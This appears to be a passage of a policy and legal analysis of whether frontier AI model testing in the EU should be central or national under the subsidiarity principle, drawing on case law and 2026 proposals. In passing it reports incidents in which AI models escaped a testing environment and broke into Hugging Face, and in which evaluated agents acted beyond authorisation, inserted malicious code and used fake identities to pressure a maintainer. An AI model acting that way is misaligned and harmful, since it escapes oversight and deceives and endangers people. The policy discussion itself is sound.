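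The bargaining premise is harder to assess. Only a few companies build frontier models, most of them outside the Union, and they largely decide who gets access before release. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not give even Britain's institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. A European body could threaten more than any national institute can. At the May debate, which Anthropic declined to attend, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, pointed to the Commission's forthcoming enforcement powers, which include restricting a model on the European market. The Commission can also deal with the companies at the highest level. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in September that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support industry efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety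 push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

But regulatory power can also make developers less willing to cooperate. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories have favoured evaluations with the British institute because it has no regulatory power, and technology companies dispute whether the EU's rules apply before a model's launch. A legal right of access would let a central body test models without the developer's agreement only if that right clearly covers the period before release, and even then a reluctant company can be much less helpful than a willing one. The Commission's leverage also comes from its control over market access, which it would keep if national institutes ran the tests.

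A single procedure would give developers the same process in every Member State. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs and migration, defended EU technology rules at a San Francisco conference in April 2026. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), which reports the interview, describes Europe's appeal to investors as rules that may be more restrictive but are consistent across all Member States. CMS similarly expects centralisation to bring legal certainty to companies that operate in several countries. Central testing could also save developers a lot of time, since they have little before a release and would not want to host 27 teams one after another.

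Security concerns strengthen this point, because each additional institute that holds a model's weights is another target for thieves. Unlike most arguments on the list, this one favours a single tester and not merely a single set of rules. Even so, the Member States could get much of the benefit by agreeing that only one national institute would test each model.

### Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team

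Hungary has proposed a European team with much stronger powers than the AI Office has now. In October 2026, its government published an informal paper for international discussion on how to regulate AI more effectively and use it for humanity's benefit. One of its proposals is a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST), a group of EU experts on the safety of the most advanced AI systems (Bede 2026, citing the news agency MTI). These experts could join the work while a company was still developing and testing a model. They would assess the model's risks and could intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping its development if they considered it dangerous.

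FAST would thus both examine models and decide what follows from the results, and it would do so much earlier than a release test. The timing matters because models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites the New York Times' finding that enforcement was unclear in this case because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. An evaluation scheduled for the week before launch would not have prevented the breach. Experts inside the company might have noticed the weak containment earlier, though they might also have missed it.

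Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the initiative on 1 December 2026 as he arrived in Brussels for a meeting of telecommunications ministers. He wanted the Union to act as one and initiate an international agreement, and he called for concrete measures beyond studies and ministerial declarations. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made similar proposals, including a role for independent outside experts in development and testing. But he argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take up these proposals. He added that European countries could act much more effectively together than separately.

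That last claim nearly restates the better-achievement condition. It doesn't establish insufficiency, since separate national action could still be good enough. His criticism of voluntary commitments compares governments with companies, so it supports public testing at either the national or EU level. Tanács was making a political case and did not frame it in terms of subsidiarity, but a Commission official drafting a law on FAST would also have to show that national action is insufficient.

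The official would also have to find a legal basis. Article 114 concerns the internal market, and a model in training is not yet on any market. The Union could argue that it must stop dangerous development early to protect that market later, but this requires a broader reading of the article than a release test would. The Union would also struggle to make a laboratory in California obey an order to stop training, except by threatening to keep the finished model out of Europe.

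A "group of EU experts" could be made up of Commission staff or specialists on loan from national institutes. Using national specialists would be easier to reconcile with subsidiarity, because the Member States would supply the expertise and the Union would mainly organise it.

### Other calls for a European evaluator

The Commission plans to support an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models in 2027. In its action plan, it says that most leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU, and that the EU urgently needs some of this expertise within its borders. The capacity must cover cybersecurity and would give developers the option of an independent European evaluator. It would also support the AI Office's regulatory work and give early warning of risks in other fields, such as biotechnology.

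This argument is mainly that the Union can achieve the goal better than Member States can, since pooling scarce specialists brings economies of scale. But the Commission compares Europe with the rest of the world, and an institute in Munich would bring expertise into the Union just as well as one in Brussels. The Commission also wants its planned capacity to build on Member States' know-how and join a wider group of competing evaluators, so its plan is a poor precedent for a single official tester.

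The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers make a similar argument. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 joint statement by the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. It also calls for stronger testing for high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses. The recommendation would support the insufficiency condition if national governments could not achieve this independence. The advisers do not argue that they cannot, and a well-funded national institute could be as independent of a Californian company as an EU body.

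An open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government, bears more directly on who should test. The signatories include the civil-society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, as well as two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They also want the Commission to be ready to use its full range of enforcement powers.

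This is a good argument for public verification and a reasonable one for the better-achievement condition. Since the Commission already has exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models, it needs enough expertise to tell whether a developer's report is credible. But it could verify reports without testing every model from scratch, by repeating selected tests or asking a national institute to repeat them.

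MEPs have mostly called for European action in more general terms. At the May 2026 committee debate, Leila Chaibi, a French MEP from The Left, wanted the EU to develop its own "sovereign capabilities", and the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose asked whether it had the money and skills to defend itself. Two weeks later, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports, four large political groups called for a dedicated European strategy against the risks of relying on foreign models. These MEPs were worried about cyber defence and dependence on American companies. They assumed that the Union was the right level for action, and their remarks do little to show that testing meets either condition.

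Some statements that could be cited in support of a central EU tester favour a different arrangement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries joined the Commission in September 2026 in calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. Her warning supports the cross-border premises, but she used it to press for an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which presupposes that they continue to exist.

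The AI Office's record is also a problem for supporters of central testing. In autumn 2026, Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP and an ally of von der Leyen, accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the AI Office's safety unit at just over 40 people. A fair application of the better-achievement condition would compare national institutes with the central tester the Union could realistically build, rather than with an ideal one.

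### Common rules or a common tester

Most of the premises support common rules more directly than central testing. If one state might test laxly, the Union can oblige every state to apply the same minimum standard. If companies want one procedure, mutual recognition would let them take one test and use the result everywhere. And if one test can serve 27 governments, it can do so whether the Commission or an institute in Paris runs it. Proportionality would then favour a common standard over central testing.

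Martino Lena's analysis adds to this objection, although she is writing about transparency, not subsidiarity. She argues that access to models is necessary, but that extra evaluators would still judge models by standards the developers had set. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have complied. That choice is cautious and defensible, but another tester could make a different one and report a different level of danger. A central laboratory that adopted a developer's scoring rule would rely on that developer's judgement. Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. She proposes that the AI Office instead maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare and challenge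 them. The AI Office could maintain this list without running any tests.

Supporters of central testing can reasonably reply that a written standard can't guarantee a good test. A standard can require a team to spend three weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, but it can't make the team good at it. Common rules would also make a weak institute harder to spot, because when it finds nothing, its report may look much like that of a strong institute that examined a safe model. Under mutual recognition, a developer could take its model to the weaker institute and get a result valid in all 27 EU countries.

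Their second reason is speed. A single team could change its methods as soon as it discovered a new way around a safeguard, while 27 institutes under a common standard might have to wait for a committee to revise the standard. The argument also applies to inspectors inside a laboratory, as in the Hungarian plan, because they would have to decide within days whether a training run was safe to continue.

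This reply works well against a system in which all 27 states test and a pass from any one of them is final, but it is much weaker if a few strong institutes do the testing, exchange staff and check each other's results, and the AI Office can repeat a doubtful test. Supporters of central testing would have to show that such a group would still be too uneven or too slow. One way to find out would be to have several institutes test the same model independently. Large differences between their results would strengthen the case for a single team.

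## The case for national testing under common rules

Supporters of national testing can accept that only the Union can adopt a test standard that binds all 27 Member States, so the insufficiency condition holds for setting the standard. Running the tests is a separate task. If a few capable institutes can do it well enough for everyone, the condition fails for that task and the Union should leave it to them. Nobody seems to have made this argument about frontier models under Article 5(3), so it has to rest on general writing about subsidiarity and on what testing involves.

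### Whether cooperation counts as national action

Article 5(3) refers to what "the Member States", in the plural, can achieve. Two other texts, both quoted in Martinico's *Dating Cinderella*, used narrower wording. The preamble to the European Parliament's 1984 draft treaty compared common institutions with "the States acting independently". The Amsterdam guidelines referred to "Member States alone" in one place and simply to Member States in another. Even "alone" is ambiguous, because two governments that exchange test results without involving the Union are, in a sense, acting alone.

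The Court of Justice has used language less helpful to the case for national testing. Panara, in *Subsidiarity vs. Autonomy in the EU*, counts 44 cases since 1993 in which the Court dealt with subsidiarity. In one, on tobacco products, it held that the Member States could not sufficiently remove trade barriers "individually". Advocate General Juliane Kokott, whose opinions advise but do not bind the Court, wrote in a later tobacco case that if some Member States cannot act, this indicates that the first condition is met. On her approach, the lack of a testing institute in Latvia would count in favour of Union action even if France had an excellent one.

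But in both cases the Union aimed to align national laws, which governments cannot do by sharing information. One government can, however, share the result of a model test with the others. Latvia needs that result more than it needs a laboratory, so its lack of a laboratory matters less than Kokott's remark suggests.

Taken literally, the cooperation reading would prevent the Union from doing almost anything, since governments can in principle agree among themselves on any subject. A more reasonable version would count only cooperation that already works or that governments have good reason to keep up. Little such cooperation exists so far in frontier testing. In July 2026, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) agreed that the two countries' AI safety institutes would share best practices and exchange expertise. Its conclusions on AI safety do not mention sharing test results, let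 alone accepting each other's.

### One test for 27 governments

Mutual recognition could turn this loose cooperation into a system. An EU law would set out which abilities testers must examine, by what methods and with how much effort. It would assign each new model to one qualified institute, so that the developer would normally face one test per model instead of 27 and could not pick the most lenient institute. The institute would send its report to the other governments and the AI Office, and any of them could request a second test on stated grounds within a fixed period. The AI Office would then decide how to act on the results.

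The EU already relies on notified bodies, whose certificates are valid in every Member State, for many products. A similar arrangement for medicines, however, worked badly.

The common rules would have to bind testers as well as developers. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes an accident at Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute had given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. A careless test in one country can therefore harm people in others. This is a good reason for common laboratory safety rules, but a weak one for a central laboratory, which could make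 the same mistake.

The Court's case law poses a more serious problem for combining a common standard with national testing. When Estonia challenged the EU's accounting directive, it argued that the Member States were better placed to decide how to spare small companies excessive paperwork. The Court replied that reducing paperwork and keeping accounts comparable were interdependent aims, because different national rules for small companies could undermine the common ones. Panara reports that the Court also rejected Estonia's demand for a separate subsidiarity assessment of each provision. A Commission lawyer could similarly argue that a common test standard is worth little if national institutes apply it unevenly.

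Kokott wrote that even where common rules are justified, the Union can usually assume that national authorities are better at implementing them, monitoring compliance and imposing penalties, given national and local features. Panara finds it unclear whether she based this on subsidiarity or only on the nature of directives, which leave implementation to the Member States. Her reasoning also fits the inspection of tobacco shops better than the testing of an AI model, which is mostly the same everywhere. Supporters of national testing would need to identify an aspect of testing that differs between countries.

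### Classified knowledge

The most plausible reason to keep testing national is that some tests depend on knowledge governments keep secret. To judge whether a model's instructions for a chemical weapon would work, a tester has to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A cyber tester might want to test whether a model can discover a software flaw that an intelligence service knows about and has never disclosed. An attacker could learn what the service considers difficult from the test questions alone.

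A government that gave such material to a Union laboratory would lose some control over who saw it. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a Member State to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Commission therefore could not order France to share its files on nerve agents. A French institute could use those files in its own tests and pass on only its conclusions.

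This is a good argument for national involvement in biological, chemical and cyber tests. It is a weaker argument for keeping all testing national, since few Member States have such knowledge and some tests, such as whether a model can carry out AI research, do not require it. National specialists with security clearance could also join a Union team, if their governments let them share what they know.

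Secrecy also makes mutual recognition harder. If the French institute reported that a model was safe but could not explain why, the other 26 governments would have to trust its judgment. They might trust a close ally with a good record, but a legal duty to accept such a report would be much harder to defend.

### What the national security clauses protect

Article 4(2) TEU requires the Union to respect essential state functions and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act applies this to AI by leaving Member States' national security competences unaffected and excluding AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

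These provisions protect a government's freedom to study models for its own security. If the AI Office had already tested a chatbot, Germany could still examine whether the chatbot would help someone attack the German power grid. But the provisions do not give Germany's testers a right to see the model before release, so a developer could refuse them access.

Neither provision takes a commercial model out of Union law. A model that a company sells to law firms and schools does not serve national security exclusively, even if an intelligence service also buys it. The Court of Justice has also held that Article 4(2) does not exempt a national measure from Union law merely because its purpose is national security. That case, *Privacy International* (2020), concerned a British law that required telecommunications companies to give bulk data to the security agencies. A Union rule requiring developers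 to submit a model for testing before they sell it would likewise govern what companies do on the market.

A government therefore could not use Article 4(2) to block a central test of a commercial model, and the Union could not use a central test as a reason to close a national security institute. Article 4(2) might still affect the subsidiarity test. Kokott thought the comparison between levels could involve weighing the Union's general interest against a Member State's national identity or fundamental interests. A state might argue on this basis that a central tester should not have to see its secrets, but arguing against having a central tester at all would be harder.

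### Who defends national testing

Pralle, Frei and colleagues come closest to defending national testing in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), though they do not frame their argument in terms of subsidiarity. They argue that national security is each Member State's responsibility, whereas the AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market and by harms that can spread at scale. That definition does not depend on how exposed any single country is. For example, if a model were unusually good at exploiting the signalling software of one country's railways, that country's government would want to know, even if the effect on the Union as a whole was small.

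They also suggest that a security institute should look beyond the models the Act classifies as having systemic risk to specialised ones, such as genome models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But they want national capacity "alongside" EU-level and international cooperation. Their argument supports having a German institute but doesn't settle whether the AI Office should run its own tests.

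Governments have also been cautious. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create the institute, whose tasks include developing shared standards with international partners, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The German government says the institute should complement the AI Act, not duplicate it. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) similarly describes that partnership as complementing existing EU frameworks.

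In their July conclusions, France and Germany supported more harmonised rules for satellite services in Europe on condition that these respected the Member States' competences, particularly in security and defence. They attached no such condition to their plans for AI safety, but this may be only because nobody had proposed a central tester they felt they had to resist.

### The argument from self-government

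A community may also have reason to decide for itself even when a higher level of government would perform better. In *Survey Article* (1998), the philosopher Andreas Follesdal argued that people agreed on subsidiarity only because they left its meaning obscure. He compared five justifications for it that lead to very different institutions.

Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) examines whether an AI could legitimately govern people. It takes from Follesdal's work the idea that self-government is valuable in itself, so a community may prefer to keep a task even when a higher level would perform it more efficiently.

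*The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) traces the strongest versions of this idea to two sources. Johannes Althusius, an early seventeenth-century Calvinist thinker, based the state on agreements among smaller communities and limited common action to what each considered in its own interest. American confederalists, who feared tyranny, wanted local governments to have vetoes so that individuals could choose freely where their choices harmed nobody else. Releasing a frontier model does not meet that condition. A country that tests carelessly also puts its neighbours at risk, and they have the same claim to govern themselves.

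Self-government is also a better argument for national control over release decisions than for national control over tests. Release decisions depend on how much danger a society should accept in return for a useful technology, which is a political question. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is mostly a factual question, which tests can help answer. National testing under common rules would leave the measurement to the Member States but give much of the political choice to the Union, which would write the standard. Someone who cared mainly about self-government would probably want the Union to run the tests and the Member States to decide how much danger to accept.

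Supporters can reply that testers also make political choices when they decide what to look for. Wählisch reports that the industry association Bitkom wants the German institute to focus on frontier models' threats to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and AI use in fields such as employment and healthcare. A parliament with its own experts can also check what EU officials or a developer tell it. These are good reasons for a country to have an institute, but they don't show that the EU should not have one too.

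Defenders of national control can no longer rely confidently on Follesdal. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, considers theories that shield local units from interference less justifiable than theories that promote the interests of individual persons, and he adds that the person-centred theories offer weaker support for subsidiarity. Under a person-centred theory, a Latvian laboratory would be worth having only if it helped protect people in Riga from the misuse of a model or served some other interest of theirs, such as having a say in the decision.

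### Whether Article 5(3) protects self-government

Panara argues that the subsidiarity article promotes efficient government and protects national autonomy only where the two do not conflict. He does not consider it a true autonomy clause, which would keep some tasks at the lower level even when that is less efficient. The Court asks which level can better achieve an aim the Union has already chosen, and it has never annulled a Union act for breaching subsidiarity. Panara finds no presumption in favour of the Member States in the Court's reasoning, although the Committee of the Regions reads the article as creating one.

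He thinks the Treaties protect national autonomy mainly through their legal bases, which limit what the Union may do at all. If he is right, a government that wanted to keep testing at the national level would do better to argue that Article 114 does not permit a central tester than to rely on subsidiarity.

Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli complain that the Lisbon Treaty's version of subsidiarity grants "undue privileges to the state", by which they mean that it puts the interests of states ahead of those of individuals. This complaint is compatible with Panara's view that states get little help from the principle in court.

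The treaty's wording favours self-government more than the case law does. The word "sufficiently" leaves the Member States any task they do well enough, even if the Union would do it better. This is a limited form of what Panara expects from an autonomy clause, though he thinks even this first condition comes down to a comparison of efficiency. The Court has sometimes skipped the condition, as in *Swedish Match* (2018), another tobacco case, where it went straight to whether the Union could achieve the aim better. According to Kokott, the Court should step in only if the legislators have made a manifest error.

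Legislators and national parliaments apply the subsidiarity test before any judge does, and they can read "sufficiently" literally. They would still need a standard for what is sufficient, which the Treaty does not supply. Burbidge (2017), in *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity*, sees a contradiction here, because subsidiarity appeals to local bodies' ability to decide for themselves while an outside standard determines which level gets to decide. The standard would presumably be strict for frontier models. If failing to detect a dangerous ability could lead to thousands of deaths, few people would call a national test good enough when a clearly better one was available. Member states therefore have less room to decide for themselves as the possible harm grows.

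### When a company or government stops cooperating

Voluntary cooperation can fail just when other governments need it. Wählisch points out that the British institute can identify a dangerous ability but cannot necessarily make a company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Its access depends on the companies, so it has a reason not to criticise them too harshly. Governments can also change their priorities. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. A new government in Paris or Berlin could likewise redirect its institute, or stop sharing results. Pralle and colleagues warn that, until Germany builds its own capacity, it depends substantially on what institutes abroad choose to share.

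A government may also have too little reason to protect people elsewhere. Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an Advocate General, argued in a case on mobile roaming charges that national regulators had no incentive to limit what their operators charged foreign networks, because customers in other countries ultimately paid. Governments have more incentive to test AI models properly, since a dangerous model also threatens their own country. But a government that hosts a promising AI company might be tempted to test its models less strictly.

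The best reply is that cooperation need not be voluntary. Union law could oblige each institute to test the models assigned to it and share the results, and oblige the other Member States to accept them. The Commission can take a government that breaks such a law to the Court of Justice, but such cases can take years, so the law would also need a faster remedy. If an institute refused a test or missed its deadline, another institute or the AI Office could take over. The Commission can already evaluate models itself or through independent experts, so this would be a modest extension of its role. It would also respect the words "in so far as", because the Union would run a test only where a Member State had failed to.

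Even if the Union had to compel governments to cooperate, testing would remain national action because national staff would still run the tests. An opponent could object that compelled cooperation is no longer national action, but that is true only of the duty to cooperate, which the Union alone could impose on unwilling governments.

However, compulsory testing would put developers' trust at risk, because they have favoured institutes without regulatory power. To keep that trust, Pralle and colleagues suggest that the German institute might share only general findings, not tied to any one developer, with the two national enforcement agencies that currently house it. An institute could not keep that distance from enforcement if its reports could keep a model off the market. Germany designed its institute as a scientific adviser without regulatory powers, so it would have to change that design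 or create a separate official tester.

Article 346 would also limit the cooperation Union law could compel, since a government could still withhold classified findings. A central laboratory would face the same limit, and it would have no intelligence service of its own to supply the missing information.

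## The case that the test cannot decide the question

Gareth Davies (2006), in *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time*, doubts that Article 5(3) can settle disputes like the one between central and national testing, though both sides assume it can. The article requires a comparison of what the Member States and the Union can do to achieve "the objectives of the proposed action", and the Union has already chosen those objectives. If it has chosen uniformity, only the Union can deliver it, so there is nothing left to compare.

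Davies, an EU lawyer, illustrates this with two imaginary laws, one replacing national contract law with a common code and the other giving every high school in the Union the same curriculum. Either could plausibly rest on the Union's internal-market powers, since unfamiliar contract law discourages small firms from dealing abroad and a change of school system discourages families from moving. Most people would think both laws went much too far. Yet subsidiarity offers no convincing reason against them, because no Member State acting alone can remove the differences between its laws and everyone else's. Davies adds that the principle would not even rule out making English the language of the EU.

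Davies argues that subsidiarity gives Member States a right to do the Union's work where they are capable of it, but no say in what that work should be. One could object that they need only achieve the objective "sufficiently", and that offering extra classes to children who arrive from abroad is perhaps good enough. He thinks this strains the meaning of the word. People who make this objection usually mean that the remaining benefit of Union action isn't worth the loss of a national school system. They are weighing a Union aim against a national interest, and Article 5(3) makes no provision for that.

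He traces the problem to the principle's Catholic origins. In a church whose aims nobody disputes, it makes sense to let the priest decide how often the choir practises. But the Union and its Member States are two sets of lawmakers with overlapping powers and sometimes conflicting aims.

No government wants companies to sell frontier models that help people make nerve agents, and much of the dispute is about who should test for that danger. Davies accepts that subsidiarity is useful for dividing up work when governments share a goal, and he includes safety rules among those that national agencies can often enforce perfectly well. His objection to subsidiarity is therefore weaker for running the tests than for setting the standard or deciding whether to release a model, where governments may disagree about how much risk to accept.

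### Three ways to word the aim

Davies wrote long before anyone tested frontier models, but his objection is easy to apply to them. Suppose a Commission official drafting a law on pre-deployment testing can choose between three statements of the law's objective.

The first is "uniform testing across the Union". The insufficiency condition holds almost by definition, because each government controls only how its own institute tests models. Even if all 27 governments agreed on one protocol, their teams would differ in skill and might reach different conclusions about the same model. The better-achievement condition also holds, since a single laboratory would at least apply its own methods consistently. The official could therefore justify central testing without knowing whether any national institute tested models well.

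The second objective is "no dangerous model released untested". Nobody knows which models are dangerous before testing them, so every frontier model would need a test. The insufficiency condition holds for the legal duty to test, because one country without such a duty would leave a gap, and the objective allows no gaps. The Union could close the gap with one law, so the better-achievement condition also holds. But this objective requires only one competent test per model, by either a national or a Union body. To decide who should run the tests, the official would have to find out whether a few national institutes could cover every model in time, and whether a Union team would do it more reliably.

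The third is "each government knows the risks it faces". A government with a good institute and access to the model can achieve this alone, and it may be the only one able to check the model against its own secrets. Other governments need someone else's results. If they can get these from another Member State, and if that counts as national action, running the tests does not meet the insufficiency condition. Two supporting rules probably do meet it: a duty on developers to give access and a duty on institutes to share their findings. Latvia would struggle to impose the first on a company in California and cannot impose the second on France. The Union is better placed to impose both.

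| Stated objective | Insufficiency condition for running the tests | Better-achievement condition for running the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uniform testing across the Union" | Holds by definition | Holds almost by definition | The Union sets the standard and runs the tests |
| "No dangerous model released untested" | Depends on what national institutes can do | Depends on how good a Union team would be | The Union makes testing compulsory, and evidence decides who runs the tests |
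| "Each government knows the risks it faces" | Fails if governments reliably share results | Doubtful, since a Union team would lack national secrets | National institutes run the tests, and Union law secures access and sharing |

The facts about AI models and testers are the same in all three cases, yet the result ranges from a central laboratory to no laboratory, which supports Davies. The second wording is harder for him to dismiss because its aim is to prevent a harm rather than to set up a particular arrangement, so the result depends on evidence about testers. The subsidiarity test can therefore help decide the question, provided that the official doesn't define the aim in a way that assumes the answer.

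A law based on Article 114 must serve the internal market, so its drafters have to point to actual or likely differences between national laws, which no Member State can remove alone. Recital 176 of the AI Act also includes the internal market among the Act's aims. Davies calls powers like Article 114 "functional" because the Treaties define them by purpose rather than subject. The Union can therefore use them in fields that governments regard as their own, such as health. Subsidiarity should matter most in these fields, and Davies finds it bizarre that it seems to have no effect there.

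### How closely the Court has looked

The Court of Justice has had many opportunities to stop legislators from defining a law's aim so that only EU action can achieve it. In the first of the main cases (C-84/94, 1996), the United Kingdom challenged the Working Time Directive, which among other things limited the average working week to 48 hours. It complained that nobody had shown a cross-border problem that national laws could not handle, but it used this only to support its argument about the directive's legal basis, and it told the Court that it was not pleading subsidiarity separately. The Court replied in one paragraph, using the reasoning Davies objects to. It held that once the Council had found it necessary to improve and harmonise workers' protection, achieving this through minimum requirements "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action".

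The United Kingdom did win a minor point. The directive said that the weekly rest period should in principle include Sunday. The Court struck this out for lack of a legal basis, because the treaty article covered only health and safety and the Council had not explained why Sunday was better for workers' health than any other day.

When Germany challenged a directive requiring every Member State to have a scheme to protect bank deposits (C-233/94), it focused on the legislators' reasons. The Court of Justice (1997) did not require them to mention subsidiarity by name. It was satisfied with their statement that the Member States could not adequately achieve the directive's aim and that the scale of the action made the Community the best level for it. The Court also relied on the preamble's remark that an earlier, non-binding recommendation had not fully worked, which was at least some evidence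 for the insufficiency condition.

In *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01, 2002), cigarette companies challenged limits on tar and nicotine and rules on health warnings. The Court confirmed that subsidiarity applies to internal-market laws. It then defined the objective as removing trade barriers and treated differences between national laws as proof that the Member States could not achieve it individually. On this reasoning, 27 different testing regimes would count as evidence for central action even if every one of them ensured safety.

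*Vodafone* (C-58/08, 2010) concerned a regulation that capped mobile roaming charges. The subsidiarity dispute was about the cap on retail prices, which national regulators might have handled. The Court held that retail prices and the prices networks charged each other were interdependent, so the Union could reasonably regulate both.

The Court has since relied on interdependence several times, including in the Estonian accounting case (C-508/13), where Estonia also pointed out that it was ahead of others in electronic administration. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 18 June 2015*, subsidiarity is not meant to limit the Union's competence because of one Member State's situation, even if that state is more advanced than the rest. A first-rate French testing institute would therefore not be enough to defeat a law on central testing, although France,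 unlike Estonia, could share the benefit of its work with other countries.

The Court's latest ruling in this group is *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health* (C-547/14, 2016), which concerned the ban on menthol cigarettes. The challengers said that the legislators had merely recited a standard formula. The Court accepted that Member States might be better at protecting health, but held that different national rules on flavours would divide the market. It held that the Union could pursue both the health and market aims because they were interdependent.

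The Court examined the legislators' reasons a little more closely than it had in the German case. It asked whether the legislators were entitled to prefer Union action "on the basis of a detailed statement", and it looked at the Commission's proposal and impact assessment. But it regarded the adequacy of these documents as undisputed and did not examine the evidence in them.

In both the Estonian and the menthol case, the Court asked only whether the Union could achieve the objective better, without separately examining the insufficiency condition. The English texts of both judgments quote the Maastricht wording, "and can therefore", which the Lisbon Treaty had replaced years earlier. The judgments weaken the hope that the new wording would keep the two conditions separate.

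None of these challenges succeeded on subsidiarity, and Panara found no law that the Court had annulled on that ground. Weber (2025), in *Legitime Ziele im Subsidiaritätsprinzip des Art. 5 Abs. 3 EUV*, describes the Court's review as restrained and notes that the Court has promised to intervene only for obvious misjudgements. He suggests this is because judges find it hard to conclude that the Member States would do a job better when a qualified majority of their governments has voted that the Union would. Davies adds that the Court is a Union institution, which the Treaties entrust with the Union's tasks. A bias towards the Union cannot fully explain the Court's record, however, because the Court has annulled Union laws on other grounds.

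### What Article 114 allows

In 1998 the Union banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and Germany challenged the directive. The Court annulled the whole directive in 2000 (C-376/98). CVCE's *The principle of conferral of competences* summarises the judgment as holding that the internal-market article does not give the Union a general power to regulate the internal market, because such a power would contradict both the article's wording and the principle of conferral. A law based on the article has to remove real obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. Banning advertising on posters, parasols and hotel ashtrays did little to remove either. In 2003 the Union adopted a narrower ban covering mainly the press, radio and online services, and the Court upheld it.

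The legislators based the ban on oral tobacco on the internal-market article because the Union has no stand-alone power to harmonise national laws on public health, as the case note *Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court of Justice* explains. The Union would face the same difficulty if it wanted to test AI models only to protect people from biological weapons. Safety can be a decisive reason for an internal-market law, but the law must also genuinely help the market.

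A law on frontier testing would probably be easier to justify as an internal market measure than a ban on branded ashtrays. Companies sell access to their models throughout the Union, and trade would be obstructed if one country required a test that another did not. But no Member State requires developers to pass a public test before release, so the obstacle does not exist yet. The Court allows the Union to prevent future obstacles only if they are likely to arise. The Commission would therefore need evidence that governments were planning their own tests, and a serious national bill would help it more than warnings about catastrophic risk.

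If the Union wanted a separate testing agency, it would also need the power to create one. The United Kingdom argued in the *ENISA* case (C-217/04, 2006) that the internal-market article lets the Union align national laws but not set up new bodies. The dispute concerned the European Network and Information Security Agency, which mainly gave advice. The Court ruled that the Union may create a body to support harmonisation if the body's tasks are closely linked to the laws being harmonised. An agency that tested models under the AI Act and advised the Commission would fit this description fairly well.

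The Court went further in the *short selling* case (C-270/12, 2014). The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, had the power to restrict short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall. The United Kingdom objected that Article 114 could not support decisions binding on individual companies. The Court disagreed, and also found that the agency did not have too much discretion, because the law set detailed conditions for using the power and courts could review its decisions.

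One of those conditions, particularly relevant to testing, was that the agency could act only if national authorities had done nothing about a threat to markets or had not dealt with it adequately. The legislators had written something like the insufficiency condition into the agency's daily work. A European AI tester with a similar mandate would step in when national institutes missed a deadline or produced a poor test. By contrast, Hungary's proposed team of experts would need much tighter criteria for stopping a model's development to pass the same scrutiny.

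These agency rulings matter less if the AI Office runs the tests, because it is part of the Commission. The law would still need a valid legal basis. If the Treaties provide no specific power, the EU could turn to Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the unanimous agreement of the Member States and the European Parliament's consent. Any government opposed to central testing could then block it without mentioning subsidiarity.

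### Whether proportionality would do better

Davies wants the Court to rely on proportionality. In its full form, the principle requires that a measure help to achieve its objective, that it go no further than necessary, and that its benefits justify the harm it does. The treaty article states only the second requirement, but Davies considers all three an accepted part of EU law. Under the third, a government could concede that a law works and that nothing milder would work as well, and still argue that it takes away too much national autonomy. Davies compares such a law to posting two police officers on every street corner, which might be the only way to prevent street crime entirely but would still be excessive.

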